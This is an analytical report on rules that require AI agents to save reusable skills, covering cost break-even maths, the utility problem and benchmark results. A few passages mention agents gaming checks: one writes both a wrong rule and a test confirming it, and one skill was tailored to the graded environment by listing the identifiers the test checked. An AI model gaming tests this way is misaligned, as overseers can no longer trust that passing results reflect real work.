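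The last argument is that people can read a skill. Y Combinator's finance staff used to explain their procedures to engineers, who turned them into software. The company then built agents whose instructions the staff could write in English, so the people who knew the procedure could also check it. A written file is less useful if nobody knows it exists, a problem the skillify file attributes to Hermes Agent and similar systems, which save skills in the background. In the conference talk, Tan also called for a record of where each stored fact came from.

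Figures for these benefits are scarce. One comes from Y Combinator's events, where an agent used a skill to match founders with each other. After an event, a second skill analyzed the attendees' feedback, focusing on matches they had rated only "OK", and added rules to the matching skill. "OK" ratings fell from 12% to 4% at the next event, according to *Thin Harness, Fat Skills*. This is weak evidence, because the attendees may have differed and the drop in "OK" ratings doesn't show whether the other ratings were better or worse. It also concerns revising an existing skill, so it has little bearing on whether agents should have to write new ones.

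### Objections in principle

A skill may generalise from too few cases. If ten of the 200 invoices involve a foreign bank fee and the agent picks ten invoices at random for its trial, the chance that none of them has a fee is about 59%. With three invoices, it is about 86%. The bookkeeper could find no errors in the sample and approve it, and the skill would still have no rule for fees. The agent could choose unusual invoices on purpose, but Tan's rule doesn't require this, and on a new task the agent may not know which ones are unusual. The risk is greater with Hermes Agent and the CNCF mandate, because both allow a general rule to come from a single session.

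One new rule in the event-matching skill, for example, looks as if it came from one or two companies. It puts a start-up under financial technology if the founder calls it AI infrastructure but at least 80% of its code deals with billing. That closely fits Contrail, a company in the same account with 80% of its recent code changes in billing. But the account describes Contrail's product as a tool for managing computing costs and elsewhere counts the company as AI infrastructure, so the rule would put Contrail in the wrong group.

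Capture can also waste effort on files that nobody reuses. *Skills as Compound Interest* argues that good skills come from friction, such as doing the same task twice or getting stuck in the same place, and dismisses writing a skill every day as manufacturing junk. But it makes an exception for people who already know the pattern and can write it down before it causes trouble. That exception reasonably supports /learn, where the user supplies the procedure. It doesn't cover an agent that must write a skill for a task that neither it nor the user has done.

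Under Tan's test, the agent has failed if the user must ask for something twice. A user who has to repeat a request will notice that the agent didn't save a skill it needed, but no one has a reason to complain about a saved skill that nobody needed. The test therefore counts only the first kind of error, and an agent trying to pass it would save too many skills.

Tan has had problems from saving too much. According to *Thin Harness, Fat Skills*, Tan's main instruction file for Claude Code once held every quirk and lesson from past work, and the model's attention to it declined as it grew to 20,000 lines. Tan replaced it with about 200 lines of pointers to other documents. That solved the length problem, but separate files can be hard for the agent to find. After a month of building, Tan had more than 40 skills, and a check found six that the agent could not reach from any request, including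 one for tracking flights.

Gu-log reports Tan's criticism that Hermes Agent is prone to the same disorder because it doesn't test its skills. It might write a skill called "deploy-k8s" on Monday and another called "kubernetes-deploy" on Thursday for the same job. Or a skill might work for six weeks and then return nonsense because an outside service has changed. This second case undercuts the claim in *Thin Harness, Fat Skills* that skills are permanent upgrades that never degrade, since a skill can stop working even when its text stays the same.

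A rule can also produce compliance in form only. Ray Data Co's *How to really stop your agents from making the same mistakes* (2026) reports that the company had about 22 skills but had reached only the first two of Tan's ten steps. Judged by its number of skills alone, the company would look like a model adopter, but it had only the instruction files and some code, not the full set of tests that Tan considers necessary.

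Its earlier commentary on the rule against one-off work also admits that the author broke the rule several times in 48 hours, for instance by processing a book's chapters with nine sub-agents and saving no procedure. It explains that the company's existing skills came from requests made more than once. This is a sensible way to decide what to save, and close to the advice in *Skills as Compound Interest*, but Tan's test would count each of those second requests as a failure.

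Stricter enforcement wouldn't necessarily help, because the easiest thing to enforce is that a skill file exists. The CNCF's checklist covers whether the agent has created or updated a skill file and included it in the pull request, but not whether another agent has done the task using that file. Tan's checklist requires tests to pass, which is a much better standard, but the agent may write both the skill and the tests. If it has misunderstood how bank fees work, it can write a wrong rule and a test that confirms it.

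## How often must a task recur before a skill repays its cost?

An agent uses tokens to write a skill and a person spends time checking it, so the skill saves money overall only if the savings from later runs exceed those costs. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to make agents cheaper to run, accepts that a skill may cost too much for a single task but argues that reuse across many tasks can justify the cost. A short calculation shows how many tasks that takes.

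### The break-even point

Let c₀ be the cost of one run of the task without the skill and c₁ the cost with it, counting tokens, tool fees and any time a person spends on the run. Let p₀ and p₁ be the chances of success without and with the skill, and V the value of a success. On average a run is worth Vp₀ − c₀ without the skill and Vp₁ − c₁ with it, so each use of the skill gains

(c₀ − c₁) + V(p₁ − p₀).

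If n later runs use the skill, and F is the total cost of writing, reviewing and maintaining it, capture pays when

n[(c₀ − c₁) + V(p₁ − p₀)] > F.

In an invented example, matching a month's invoices costs $2.00 without a skill, because the agent has to work out the procedure, and $1.20 with one. Writing and reviewing the skill costs $8, maintenance costs nothing, and the agent succeeds equally often either way. Each use saves $0.80, so the skill breaks even at 10 runs. If the agent captures the skill first and the task never recurs, the company pays $9.20 for a job that would have cost $2.00. Capturing the skill after that single run would bring the total to $10.00, because the run would not have benefited from it.

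Eight dollars pays for only a few minutes of a bookkeeper's time. If careful review brought the total to $40, it would take 50 runs to recover the cost, which is just over four years of monthly invoices.

A skill's effect on the success rate can matter more than its saving in cost, so much depends on how good the skills that agents write for themselves are. If a correctly matched month is worth $20, a skill that raises the success rate by 5 percentage points gains another $1.00 per run and breaks even on the fifth run. A skill that lowers the success rate by 4 points loses $0.80 per run, which cancels the saving, so it never repays the $8 however often the task recurs.

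The cost of maintaining a skill depends more on how much time passes than on how often the skill is used. Suppose the bookkeeper spends $0.80 worth of time each month checking that the bank hasn't changed its fees or its export file. A monthly task would then never repay the skill's cost, but a weekly one would in about three months.

The break-even point of ten is measured in runs, while Tan's rule counts three to ten manual items, and one run can cover many items. If a run covers 200 invoices, the skill saves less than half a cent on each, so using it on the 190 that remain after ten are done manually saves only $0.76 in the first month. Tan's trial is worth doing as a check on quality, but it gives almost no evidence of whether the skill will recoup its cost.

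### Deciding without knowing how often the task will recur

When an agent first meets a task, usually nobody knows n. Computer scientists call this kind of choice the ski-rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis each day or buy a pair. Buying on the first day wastes money if the season ends on the second, but renting all winter may cost far more than buying.

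Skis cost nothing more once the skier owns them, whereas a skill only makes later runs cheaper. A closer match is the Bahncard problem, named after a German railway pass that gives a discount on every ticket. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for the Bahncard Problem*, describe a pass that costs C, reduces a ticket of price p to βp, and expires after a time T. The pass breaks even when the traveller's tickets, at full price, add up to

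γ = C / (1 − β).

The best rule that uses neither forecasts nor randomness is to pay full price until the total price of recent tickets reaches γ, then buy the pass. A traveller who follows it pays at most 2 − β times what they would have paid knowing all their future trips.

In the invoice example, C is $8 and β is 1.20 / 2.00, or 0.6. γ is therefore $20, the cost of ten manual runs, and the worst-case ratio is 1.4. The table compares this rule with three simpler ones, using the same invented figures.

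| When the agent captures the skill | Total for 1 run | 10 runs | 11 runs | 50 runs | Worst ratio to the best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | $9.20 | $20.00 | $21.20 | $68.00 | 4.6 |
| After the first run | $10.00 | $20.80 | $22.00 | $68.80 | 5.0 |
| After the tenth run | $2.00 | $28.00 | $29.20 | $76.00 | 1.4 |
| Never | $2.00 | $20.00 | $22.00 | $100.00 | Approaches 1.67 |
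| Best possible, knowing the future | $2.00 | $20.00 | $21.20 | $68.00 | 1.0 |

Waiting until after the tenth run to pay for the skill limits the possible loss, because no plan is cheaper than working by hand for the first ten runs. By the end of the tenth, the skill would have saved $0.80 a run, or $8 in total, which equals its price. In the worst case, the company then pays the $8 and the task never recurs, so it spends $28 instead of $20. If the task recurs exactly once, the total is $29.20, against a best possible $21.20. Each later run costs $1.20 whether the company paid for the skill at the start or after the tenth run, so it never spends more than $8 above the best possible total.

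An agent that never captures a skill does surprisingly well by this measure. It overpays by at most two thirds, whereas capturing a skill before a task that never recurs costs 4.6 times as much as necessary. But the dollar loss from never capturing has no limit, because it grows by $0.80 with every run past the tenth.

A worst-case rule is useful only when the future is unknown. A company that receives invoices every month can be fairly sure the task will recur, and it would save $8 over 50 runs by capturing the skill at the start instead of after the tenth run. Zhao and colleagues also study travellers who have a forecast. If travellers buy the pass on the forecast alone, there is no limit to how many times the best possible total they could spend, because a bad forecast may lead someone to buy an expensive pass for a single cheap trip. Zhao and colleagues' own rule is to buy only when both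 recent spending and forecast spending reach γ. With the invoice figures, this rule would cost at most 1.25 times the best possible total if the forecasts were perfect, and at most 1.67 times however bad they were.

A rule that requires capture before the first attempt rests entirely on a forecast that the task will recur, because there are no past runs to use as evidence. The CNCF mandate also rests entirely on that forecast in an agent's first session on a given kind of task, although the agent has done the work once before it captures the skill.

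A skill can also expire before it repays its cost. If the bank changed its export file every six months and each change required a complete rewrite, a skill used once a month would save $4.80, less than its $8 cost, before it expired. This is a pessimistic case, because repairs usually cost less than a rewrite.

The comparison with passes and skis leaves out that a skill can be better if it is written later. Skis are equally good whenever the skier buys them, but a skill written after ten months can include the refund from the fourth month and the renamed column from the seventh. To benefit, the harness has to identify the ten jobs as the same kind of task, count them, and record what happened, much as Cai and colleagues' tool-making system does.

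### The utility problem

A skill can also add a little work to all the tasks it wasn't written for. In the 1980s, Steven Minton found that these small additions could outweigh the benefits of everything a program had learned.

PRODIGY was a program that solved planning problems by searching through possible sequences of actions. It used experience to learn "control rules" for which branches of the search to try and which to skip. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states that the total benefit of applying a rule must outweigh the total computation spent testing whether it applies. PRODIGY had to test its rules at every step of the search, including the many steps where a given rule was irrelevant. As the rules accumulated, the program could become slower than before it learned any, which researchers called the utility problem.

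Francis and Ram (1994), in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, worked out when it occurs. In simplified notation, suppose the program visits m states without rules and m′ states with them, that ordinary processing costs r per state, and that testing all the rules costs t per state. Learning makes the program slower when

m′t > (m − m′)r.

As an invented example, suppose the rules cut the search from 1,000 states to 100, and each state takes 1 unit of work. That saves 900 units. If testing one rule at one state takes 0.01 units, each rule in the library adds 1 unit over the 100 remaining states, so with more than 900 rules the program does more work than it would with none.

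Francis and Ram compared this with case-based reasoning, in which a program looks up a similar past problem and adapts its solution. The program does one lookup per problem instead of one per state, so the condition becomes t > (m − m′)r. With the same numbers, the program could store 90,000 cases before retrieval took more work than it saved.

Skill libraries can resemble either design. If the harness puts every skill's description into the prompt, the model processes the whole list on every call, much as PRODIGY tested all its rules at every step. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, a library of 500 skills with 50,000 tokens of descriptions adds $0.15 to each call. A task that took 20 calls would cost an extra $3.00, more than the manual run in the invoice example, though discounts for repeated text would lower that figure. A harness that searches the library once per task and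 loads only a few matches is closer to case-based reasoning.

Searching a skill library also takes time and tokens. *SkillLens* (2026) tested a library at a quarter of its full size and then at full size. Total retrieval time rose from 18.3 to 58.7 minutes, and the main agent's token use rose by 22.7%, from 3.17 million to 3.89 million. Retrieval time therefore grew more slowly than the library, and token use grew much more slowly still.

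PRODIGY dealt with the problem by monitoring each rule in use and deleting it if testing it took more time than it saved, according to *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), a review of Minton's book on the system. It typically kept about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times as fast as before, close to its speed with hand-written rules. Minton's results therefore suggest that if agents are required to add skills, they also need a rule for removing them, but the results don't show that saving procedures is a bad idea.

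Choosing which skills to remove is harder than choosing which rules to remove from PRODIGY. Zito-Wolf points out that useless rules could be credited with some of the savings that good rules had produced, so even PRODIGY could misjudge a rule's value. How often agents use a skill doesn't reliably show its value either, since in SkillFlow-Bench, a benchmark Li cites, agents used their skills often without benefiting much. A poor PRODIGY rule mostly wasted time, because PRODIGY derived its rules by proof from a complete description of its small world. A poor skill can also make an agent's answers worse, as can choosing the wrong skill from a crowded library.

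### How often agents reuse what they save

The largest unknown in the formula is still n, and audits of several systems have found it close to zero. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems that build libraries while solving mathematics problems. The developers of both systems had reported better accuracy and attributed it to the libraries.

LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs that a program called Isabelle checks. It saves lemmas, which are small proved results that later proofs can use. Over its published runs it learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them, about 6%, were given to the model in the final step of a successful proof. Only one appeared word for word in two solutions, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found only six when they counted any lemma whose name appeared in a second solution.

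To test whether the library helped indirectly, they gave each problem its own library, so nothing could pass from one problem to the next. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. They suggest that LEGO-Prover's gains came mainly from breaking problems down and retrying failed steps.

The other system, TroVE, writes Python functions and saves them for later questions. Its final libraries held 15 functions. Across 3,201 test questions, correct answers reused a saved function three times, twice to check whether a number was prime and once to check for a perfect square. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped the system from using its library but allowed the same number of attempts at each question, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested and fell slightly in the fourth.

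Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran LEGO-Prover with three newer models in a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, and again found no direct reuse. They also found that the model copied lemmas from its library with small changes, but the lemmas it retrieved were no more likely to appear in two different solutions than those it hadn't retrieved. The lemmas were apparently too specific to help with more than one problem.

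The follow-up also found that LEGO-Prover used much more computing per attempt than a simpler method with no library: about six times as much with GPT-4o and about 14 times as much with OpenAI's o3-mini. On a fifth of the test problems, with 50 attempts per problem, GPT-4o solved 29.3% using LEGO-Prover and 23.1% using the simpler method. When LEGO-Prover was limited to the same total computing as the simpler method, it could make only nine attempts per problem and solved 23.8%, so nearly all of its lead disappeared.

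These audits are a strong warning against measuring benefits without costs, but weaker evidence about office work. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions TroVE faced had too little in common, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what they shared. Invoices, by contrast, arrive every month in much the same form. The audits are therefore more relevant to a rule that requires a skill from every session than to one limited to work known to recur.

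Reuse is also uneven in a more recent system that does benefit from its library. Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents*, tested an agent on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as email, music and payments. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, usually with three similar tasks in each. The agent writes one program to handle a whole scenario and extracts parts of it as skills only after the program works. It began the tests with 159 skills from 30 training scenarios, having already merged and generalised those skills.

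| AppWorld test set | Source of the skills | Skills used | Average scenarios per skill | Share used in two or more scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Training, unchanged | 42 | 3.7 | 59.5% |
| Normal | Learned during the test | 203 | 1.0 | 1.5% |
| Challenge | Training, unchanged | 46 | 4.5 | 58.7% |
| Challenge | Learned during the test | 638 | 1.4 | 11.1% |

Of the 203 new skills the agent used on the normal set, only about three served more than one scenario. The others could still help with the three tasks in their own scenario, but few would reach a break-even point of ten runs. By contrast, the agent used a skill for fetching the user's login details in every scenario. Some of this difference may arise because skills saved late in a test have fewer chances of reuse. Even so, a few general procedures accounted for most of the reuse, and an agent required to save everything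 would also spend resources on hundreds of skills that helped very little.

More capable models may be better at choosing which skills to save. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of 100 related tasks in fields such as law and finance, with feedback and a chance to write or revise skills after each task. GPT-4o saved more skills than the newer GPT-5.3-Codex but reused them less often, so the number of saved skills is a poor sign of whether a capture rule is working.

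Guan and colleagues also compared a skill library with leaving earlier tasks and feedback in the model's context. The average score across two strong models and three fields was 0.465 with no memory, 0.569 with the earlier context and 0.568 with a skill library. Skills did better on repeatable procedures and strict output formats, while the full context was often better for open-ended tasks. An agent's context can't keep growing forever, so a library may still be a way to keep the same benefit while using less context. But a company that compares an agent that has a skill only with one that has no memory will overestimate what the skill adds.

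### Measured savings

In the AppWorld tests, Sohrabi and colleagues compared their agent with a version that wrote each scenario's program from scratch. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent with skills solved 98.2% of the normal scenarios, and the version without them solved 96.4%. On the challenge set, which included apps absent from training, the agent with skills solved 97.8% instead of 82.0%. It also needed fewer rounds of debugging and reached high success rates after spending less on the model. A full cost comparison would also include the 30 training scenarios that produced the starting library.

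GPT-OSS 120B, a weaker model, improved the most, from 0% to 62.5% on the normal set and from 0.7% to 41.0% on the challenge set. Claude had written the starting skills, so this is mainly evidence that a strong model's skills can help a weaker one. It doesn't show that the weaker model could have built a useful library by itself.

Savings can be large when tasks repeat by design. A phone agent in *SkillDroid* (2026) turned successful runs into skills it could replay. It needed 9.2 model calls per task in the first phase of the test and 4.2 in the last, while an agent without skills stayed at about 11 to 13. Its success rate in the last phase was 91.1%, 47 percentage points higher than that of the agent without skills. Later phases repeated earlier tasks in different words, which is close to ideal for reuse. *SkillCraft* (2026), a benchmark built around repeated combinations of tool calls,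 reports that skills cut token use on its hard tasks by 77% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Agents there used each skill about three to five times on average.

Improving an existing skill can save far more tokens than it uses. *SkillSmith* (2026) describes a method that converts a written skill into a form that takes the agent less work to interpret. Each conversion used about 3,100 tokens, and across tests of nine skills, the tokens the agents needed to solve their tasks fell from 742,000 to 343,000. An agent therefore recovers the tokens used for conversion almost immediately. However, these figures exclude the tokens used to write the original skill, and they compare the converted skill with the original rather than with having no skill.

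Creating a skill from scratch can cost far more than the $8 of the invoice example. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes agents that write code to control a body in a simulator. Seven finished skills cost $384 in model fees, or about $55 each. Another $278 was spent on three attempts that produced no skill, which raises the cost per finished skill to about $95. Adding simulator time at ordinary rental prices would bring that to roughly $150 to $200. The finished code then runs with no model fees. The experiment doesn't give a break-even point, because it included no formal test of a model controlling the body directly.

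*EvoClawBench* (2026) estimates break-even points for skills written before the task and after it. It tested OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, on 12 tasks. Both kinds of skill slightly lowered scores, and runs that reused them were no cheaper than runs without them, so by the formula no number of reuses would recover the money spent. The skills did save some time per run. A skill written beforehand needed 14 reuses to make up for the time spent writing it, and one written afterwards needed nine. For a monthly task, that means 14 months and nine months respectively.

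## Do agents do better when they write a skill before the task?

Agents usually don't do better if they write the skill from general knowledge and nobody tests it. In the most direct experiment, agents did worse with skills they had written beforehand than with no skills, although flaws in the experiment may account for much of the loss. Agents do benefit from good skills that people have written. In some experiments, they also did better when they researched a skill, tried it out and corrected it before the task.

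### How SkillsBench tests skills

The revised version of SkillsBench has 87 tasks, which Li and colleagues chose from 400 submissions. The tasks cover eight fields, including natural science, finance, office work and software engineering, and all but six would take a specialist at least an hour. A program tests each result, so no person or model has to judge it.

The curated skills supply expertise without giving away the answers. In one task, agents had to use US river data to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of runs. The curated skill named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and showed how to calculate it in Python. With that skill, agents passed 68.5% of runs.

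Curated skills raised the average pass rate across 18 pairs of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Every pair improved, by between 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 25.7 points for GLM 5.1. Skills helped most in natural science, at 28.8 points, and least in mathematics, at 9.7 points. They added 12.6 points in office work, the field closest to matching invoices.

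Most users would probably see smaller gains than SkillsBench measured. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues scored the benchmark's skills at 10.1 out of 12 for quality, against 6.2 for public skills in general. SkillsBench is also a hard test for self-generated skills, because reviewers rejected tasks that agents could do without guidance, and the remaining tasks tend to need knowledge that a model lacks.

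### Skills written in a separate session

Li and colleagues also tested self-generated skills on three of the 18 pairs. A first session received the task and could look through its files, but had to write skills for that type of task without solving it. Its only help was Anthropic's Skill Creator. A second session then received the task and the new skills, but none of the first session's reasoning.

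| Harness and model | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1 points) | 61.2% (+18.2 points) |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3 points) | 66.5% (+19.7 points) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5 points) | 60.8% (+24.8 points) |

All three agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none, and GPT-5.5 passed about a quarter fewer runs. Each score comes from about 260 runs, three for each task, so chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large. The experiment skipped one task, and five more Gemini runs have no score. If these count as failures, they account for at most about 1 point of the loss for Claude and GPT-5.5 and 3 points for Gemini.

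Under the strictest version of mandatory capture, the agent that writes the skill also does the task, with its reasons for each step still in its context. The second session in SkillsBench is more like an agent that takes over a month later with only the file. The experiment therefore shows how well a saved skill works for a new reader, not whether writing one helps the writer.

### Why the agents did worse

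To find out what went wrong, Li and colleagues read the records of a dozen runs. They picked cases where the scores differed sharply between conditions, so their findings show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

In the runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of the 12 records contain no sign that the agent opened the new skills. With curated skills, Codex opened at least one in 99.2% of runs and Gemini CLI did so in 90.4%. The experiment may therefore have presented the generated files in a way that made them easy to overlook. But an agent that ignores a skill should do about as well as one without it, so unopened skills don't explain why GPT-5.5 and Gemini each lost more than 11 points.

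The Claude runs had a different problem. In each trial, both sessions ran one after the other in the same sandbox. One task was to convert a 3D model to another file format. The first session produced a correct file and checked it, but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the agent had finished writing the skill, so the agent failed a task that it passed both with no skills and with curated ones. The setup caused this failure, but a real capture rule could have the same effect on an agent with a limited budget.

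Some agents did open their skills and followed bad advice. For a task that involved calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, one agent wrote a skill that listed as a "critical gotcha" that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres. The skill included a script to convert the units. In two later runs, agents used the script without questioning it, and their answers were wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated skill included a warning against assuming millimetres.

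Ten days after these runs, however, the maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well. The scan may have been ambiguous. If so, the skill's real fault was presenting a guess as a fact. Another skill, for measuring vital signs by radar, left out a cross-check that the curated version contained. The skill's limits on plausible results were too loose to catch its mistake.

The clearest success for self-generated skills was misleading. In a task about a web page whose layout jumped around, Claude Code passed with its own skill and failed with the curated one. But the first session had written the self-generated skill inside the environment that the test would grade. The skill named the faulty parts of that page, listed the identifiers that the test would check, and gave an order for the repairs, so it would be useless for other pages.

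In the Claude comparison, the runs with self-generated skills also used a higher effort setting than the runs without skills. More effort should normally help, so this probably made the loss look smaller than it was. Files that the first session left in the shared sandbox might have helped the second session or confused it. SkillsBench is therefore better evidence that untested skills fail to help than that they lower an agent's score by 8 to 11 points.

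### Other tests of untested skills

In the first version of SkillsBench, published in February 2026, Li and colleagues found a much smaller loss. They tested five pairs of model and harness on 84 tasks and asked each agent to write relevant procedures before solving the task in the same session. The average pass rate fell by 1.3 points, though results varied by model: Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points and GPT-5.2 lost 5.6. Curated skills raised the average across seven pairs by 16.2 points.

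An agent could hardly overlook instructions it had just written, so the February result supports the view that the separate sessions caused some of the later loss. The agents still gained nothing from writing first. Some procedures were too vague to help, such as advice to use pandas, a Python library for handling data, without saying which functions. In specialised fields such as manufacturing, agents often failed to notice that they needed special knowledge. Requiring an agent to write down its method can't fix that, because the agent doesn't know what is missing.

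*Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. (The first author is Boyin Tan, not Garry Tan of Y Combinator.) Each model wrote a skill from the task description and the criteria for success, without seeing the working files or attempting the task. A fresh agent then did the task with that skill. The test covered 207 tasks from three benchmarks.

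| Model | Tasks solved with no skill | Tasks solved with an untested skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 71 |

These differences are small enough to be chance, because each figure comes from one run per task. On the 87 SkillsBench tasks alone, GPT-5.5 solved 39 without a skill and 35 with one, a drop of 4.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues measured a drop of 11.3 points with the same model, benchmark and harness, which is another reason to attribute part of that drop to their setup.

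Seventy of the 207 tasks come from SWE-Skills-Bench, in which agents work on real software repositories. With the untested skills, GPT-5.5 solved four more of these tasks, Opus 4.8 one more, and DeepSeek one fewer. This subset is a harsh test of such skills, because the researchers who assembled it looked for tasks on which self-generated skills had done poorly. Tan and colleagues also cite SWE-Skills-Bench as finding that many public skills bring no gain, so people who publish skills don't reliably write useful ones either.

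Stronger models have come out since these tests and might write better first drafts, but the results so far show no clear trend in that direction. On SkillsBench, untested skills raised Opus 4.6's score by 1.4 points, lowered Opus 4.7's by 8.1 and raised Opus 4.8's by 2.3, though the procedure was different each time.

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the main exception. Six models wrote skills for 20 tasks, using each task's instructions and one example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the skills on 100 variations of those tasks. It passed 10.2% with no skill, 30.4% with skills written in a single pass, and 74.5% with skills written by people. The untested single-pass skills therefore tripled the success rate, even on variations that the models that wrote them hadn't seen.

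The choice of tasks helps explain this result. Zhong and colleagues kept a task only if an agent failed at least half of its attempts without a skill and could succeed with a human-written one. Agents started with a pass rate of only 10%, so even a poor skill could not lower it much. On file organisation and command-line tasks, where the starting rate was higher, the pass rate fell from 16.7% to 10.6%. On office tasks such as filling in court forms and writing offer letters, it rose from zero to 43.9%. These office tasks have clear steps that repeat, as invoice matching does, so an untested skill may be worth trying for regular work that an agent almost always gets wrong.

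The same experiment gives little support to the idea that a better model will write a better skill. Sonnet passed 28.2% with single-pass skills from Claude Opus 4.6 and 38.8% with skills it had written itself.

### What makes curated skills help or hurt

Both versions of SkillsBench suggest that agents do best with a few focused skills. The table shows the gain from curated skills in percentage points, by the number of skills provided with a task and their length.

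| Skills supplied with the task | Gain, February 2026 | Gain, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| One | +17.8 | +18.0 |
| Two or three | +18.6 | +19.0 |
| Four or more | +5.9 | +10.1 |
| Compact | +17.1 | +19.0 |
| Standard length | +10.1 | +21.5 |
| Detailed | +18.8 | +14.5 |
| Comprehensive | −2.9 | +0.7 |

The middle lengths swapped ranks between versions, so the results don't show which length is best. The longest skills did poorly in both versions, but in the revised version that result comes from only five tasks. Li and colleagues also compared different tasks, rather than testing skills of several lengths on the same task. A task that needs four long skills may be one that skills can't help with much. Still, a capture rule that rewards thoroughness would push agents towards writing the longest skills, which had the worst results.

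Curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some prescribed a more complex method than the task needed, such as elaborate optimisation in an adaptive cruise control task where a simpler method could have given a valid answer. In an exam-scheduling task, a general recipe seems to have replaced a better approach that agents would have taken without the skill. In a network security task, the skill led agents to use a tool that they couldn't debug when it failed.

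Each of these skills presented one correct method without its limits or a simpler alternative. Li and colleagues therefore propose that a skill should state what resources it uses, when it doesn't apply and what to do instead. An agent will struggle to provide this information before a task because it hasn't yet seen where the method fails.

In the ten cases where skills helped most, they raised the pass rate by an average of 67 points. They supplied details such as the official source of some data and its quirks, the exact file format that the test required, or a script with settings that already worked. A model can't easily work out such details from a task description, so it has to look them up or find them by trial and error. In SkillLearnBench, about a third of the human-written skills included scripts, while all of the single-pass skills contained only instructions.

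### Research and rehearsal

Everything so far counts against saving an untested skill. Preparing a skill in advance could still help, because an agent can consult outside sources and practise before the actual task.

Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OPENSKILL*, built a system in which an agent writes skills before it attempts a task. The agent first searches documentation, code repositories, papers and the web for a method, and collects facts it can use to check its work, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. It then writes one to four skills, and a separate session turns the facts into tests. The agent tries the task with the skills, revises them if a test fails, and repeats this up to three times. It never sees the benchmark's own tests.

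On an earlier version of SkillsBench, Opus 4.6 scored 25.5% with no skill and 43.6% with the skills from this process. GPT-5.2 rose from 25.0% to 42.1%. With human-written skills, the two models scored 44.5% and 44.8% respectively, so the skills from this process gave nearly all of the same improvement.

Yan and colleagues also tested skills that each model wrote in a single pass. With these skills, Opus 4.6 scored 1.6 points lower and GPT-5.2 scored 7.2 points higher, whereas GPT-5.2 had lost 5.6 points in the February experiment. The effect of an untested skill appears to depend heavily on the details of the setup.

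These gains don't support a rule to write a skill before the first attempt. The system writes its skills before the scored run, but by then the agent has usually tried the same task at least once. The invoice agent would match all of March's invoices, check the result against its own tests, and correct the skill before producing the list for the bookkeeper. The system also builds new skills for each task, so the scores don't show whether a skill written for March's invoices would work on April's.

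The agent's own tests only weakly predicted the benchmark's results, agreeing with the benchmark's tests in 60.7% of 84 cases. Overall, 49% of the runs earned some credit from the benchmark, compared with 57% of the runs that had passed the agent's tests. Too much revision against these tests seemed to lower scores. On SocialMaze, a set of social reasoning problems, the score was 82.7% after up to three rounds of revision but 78.0% after up to ten.

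Yan and colleagues used the same problems to separate the effects of research and testing. Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% with no skill and 74.5% with skills it wrote without research or testing. Research alone raised the score with skills to 80.6%, testing alone to 80.8%, and both together to 82.7%, 1.1 points above the score with no skill. On these problems, most of the gain from research and testing only made up for the harm done by writing a poor skill.

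### Revising a skill after a failure

An agent can also draft a skill, use it on real work and correct it when something goes wrong. This is closer to the rules that require the agent to capture a skill after doing some of the work, and it leaves open who notices the mistakes.

Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the agent tried a task, reviewed its own run and revised the skill. In the other, it could question a teacher model that had access to the human-written skill and gave hints without revealing the text. Over four rounds on office tasks, the teacher's hints raised accuracy steadily. Self-review raised it once, and then accuracy fell sharply. Zhong and colleagues conclude that an agent needs outside information to keep improving a skill, because otherwise it mostly rearranges information it already had.

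That explanation is plausible, but the four-round test covered one type of task and one model. In the main experiment, which allowed fewer rounds but used all 20 tasks and six models, the average pass rate was 31.1% after self-review and 27.5% with the teacher. Neither differs much from the 30.4% for skills written in a single pass. Sonnet also used a smaller share of the skills from the teacher's sessions, perhaps because there were more of them to sort through.

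A smaller test from the same benchmark is relevant to Garry Tan's rule of trying three to ten items first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote skills for office tasks after seeing one, three or five examples. Accuracy was 56.7% with one example, 23.3% with three and 27.8% with five. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model wrote vaguer instructions to cover all the examples. But the model only read these examples, whereas under Tan's rule it would also have the user's corrections to learn from.

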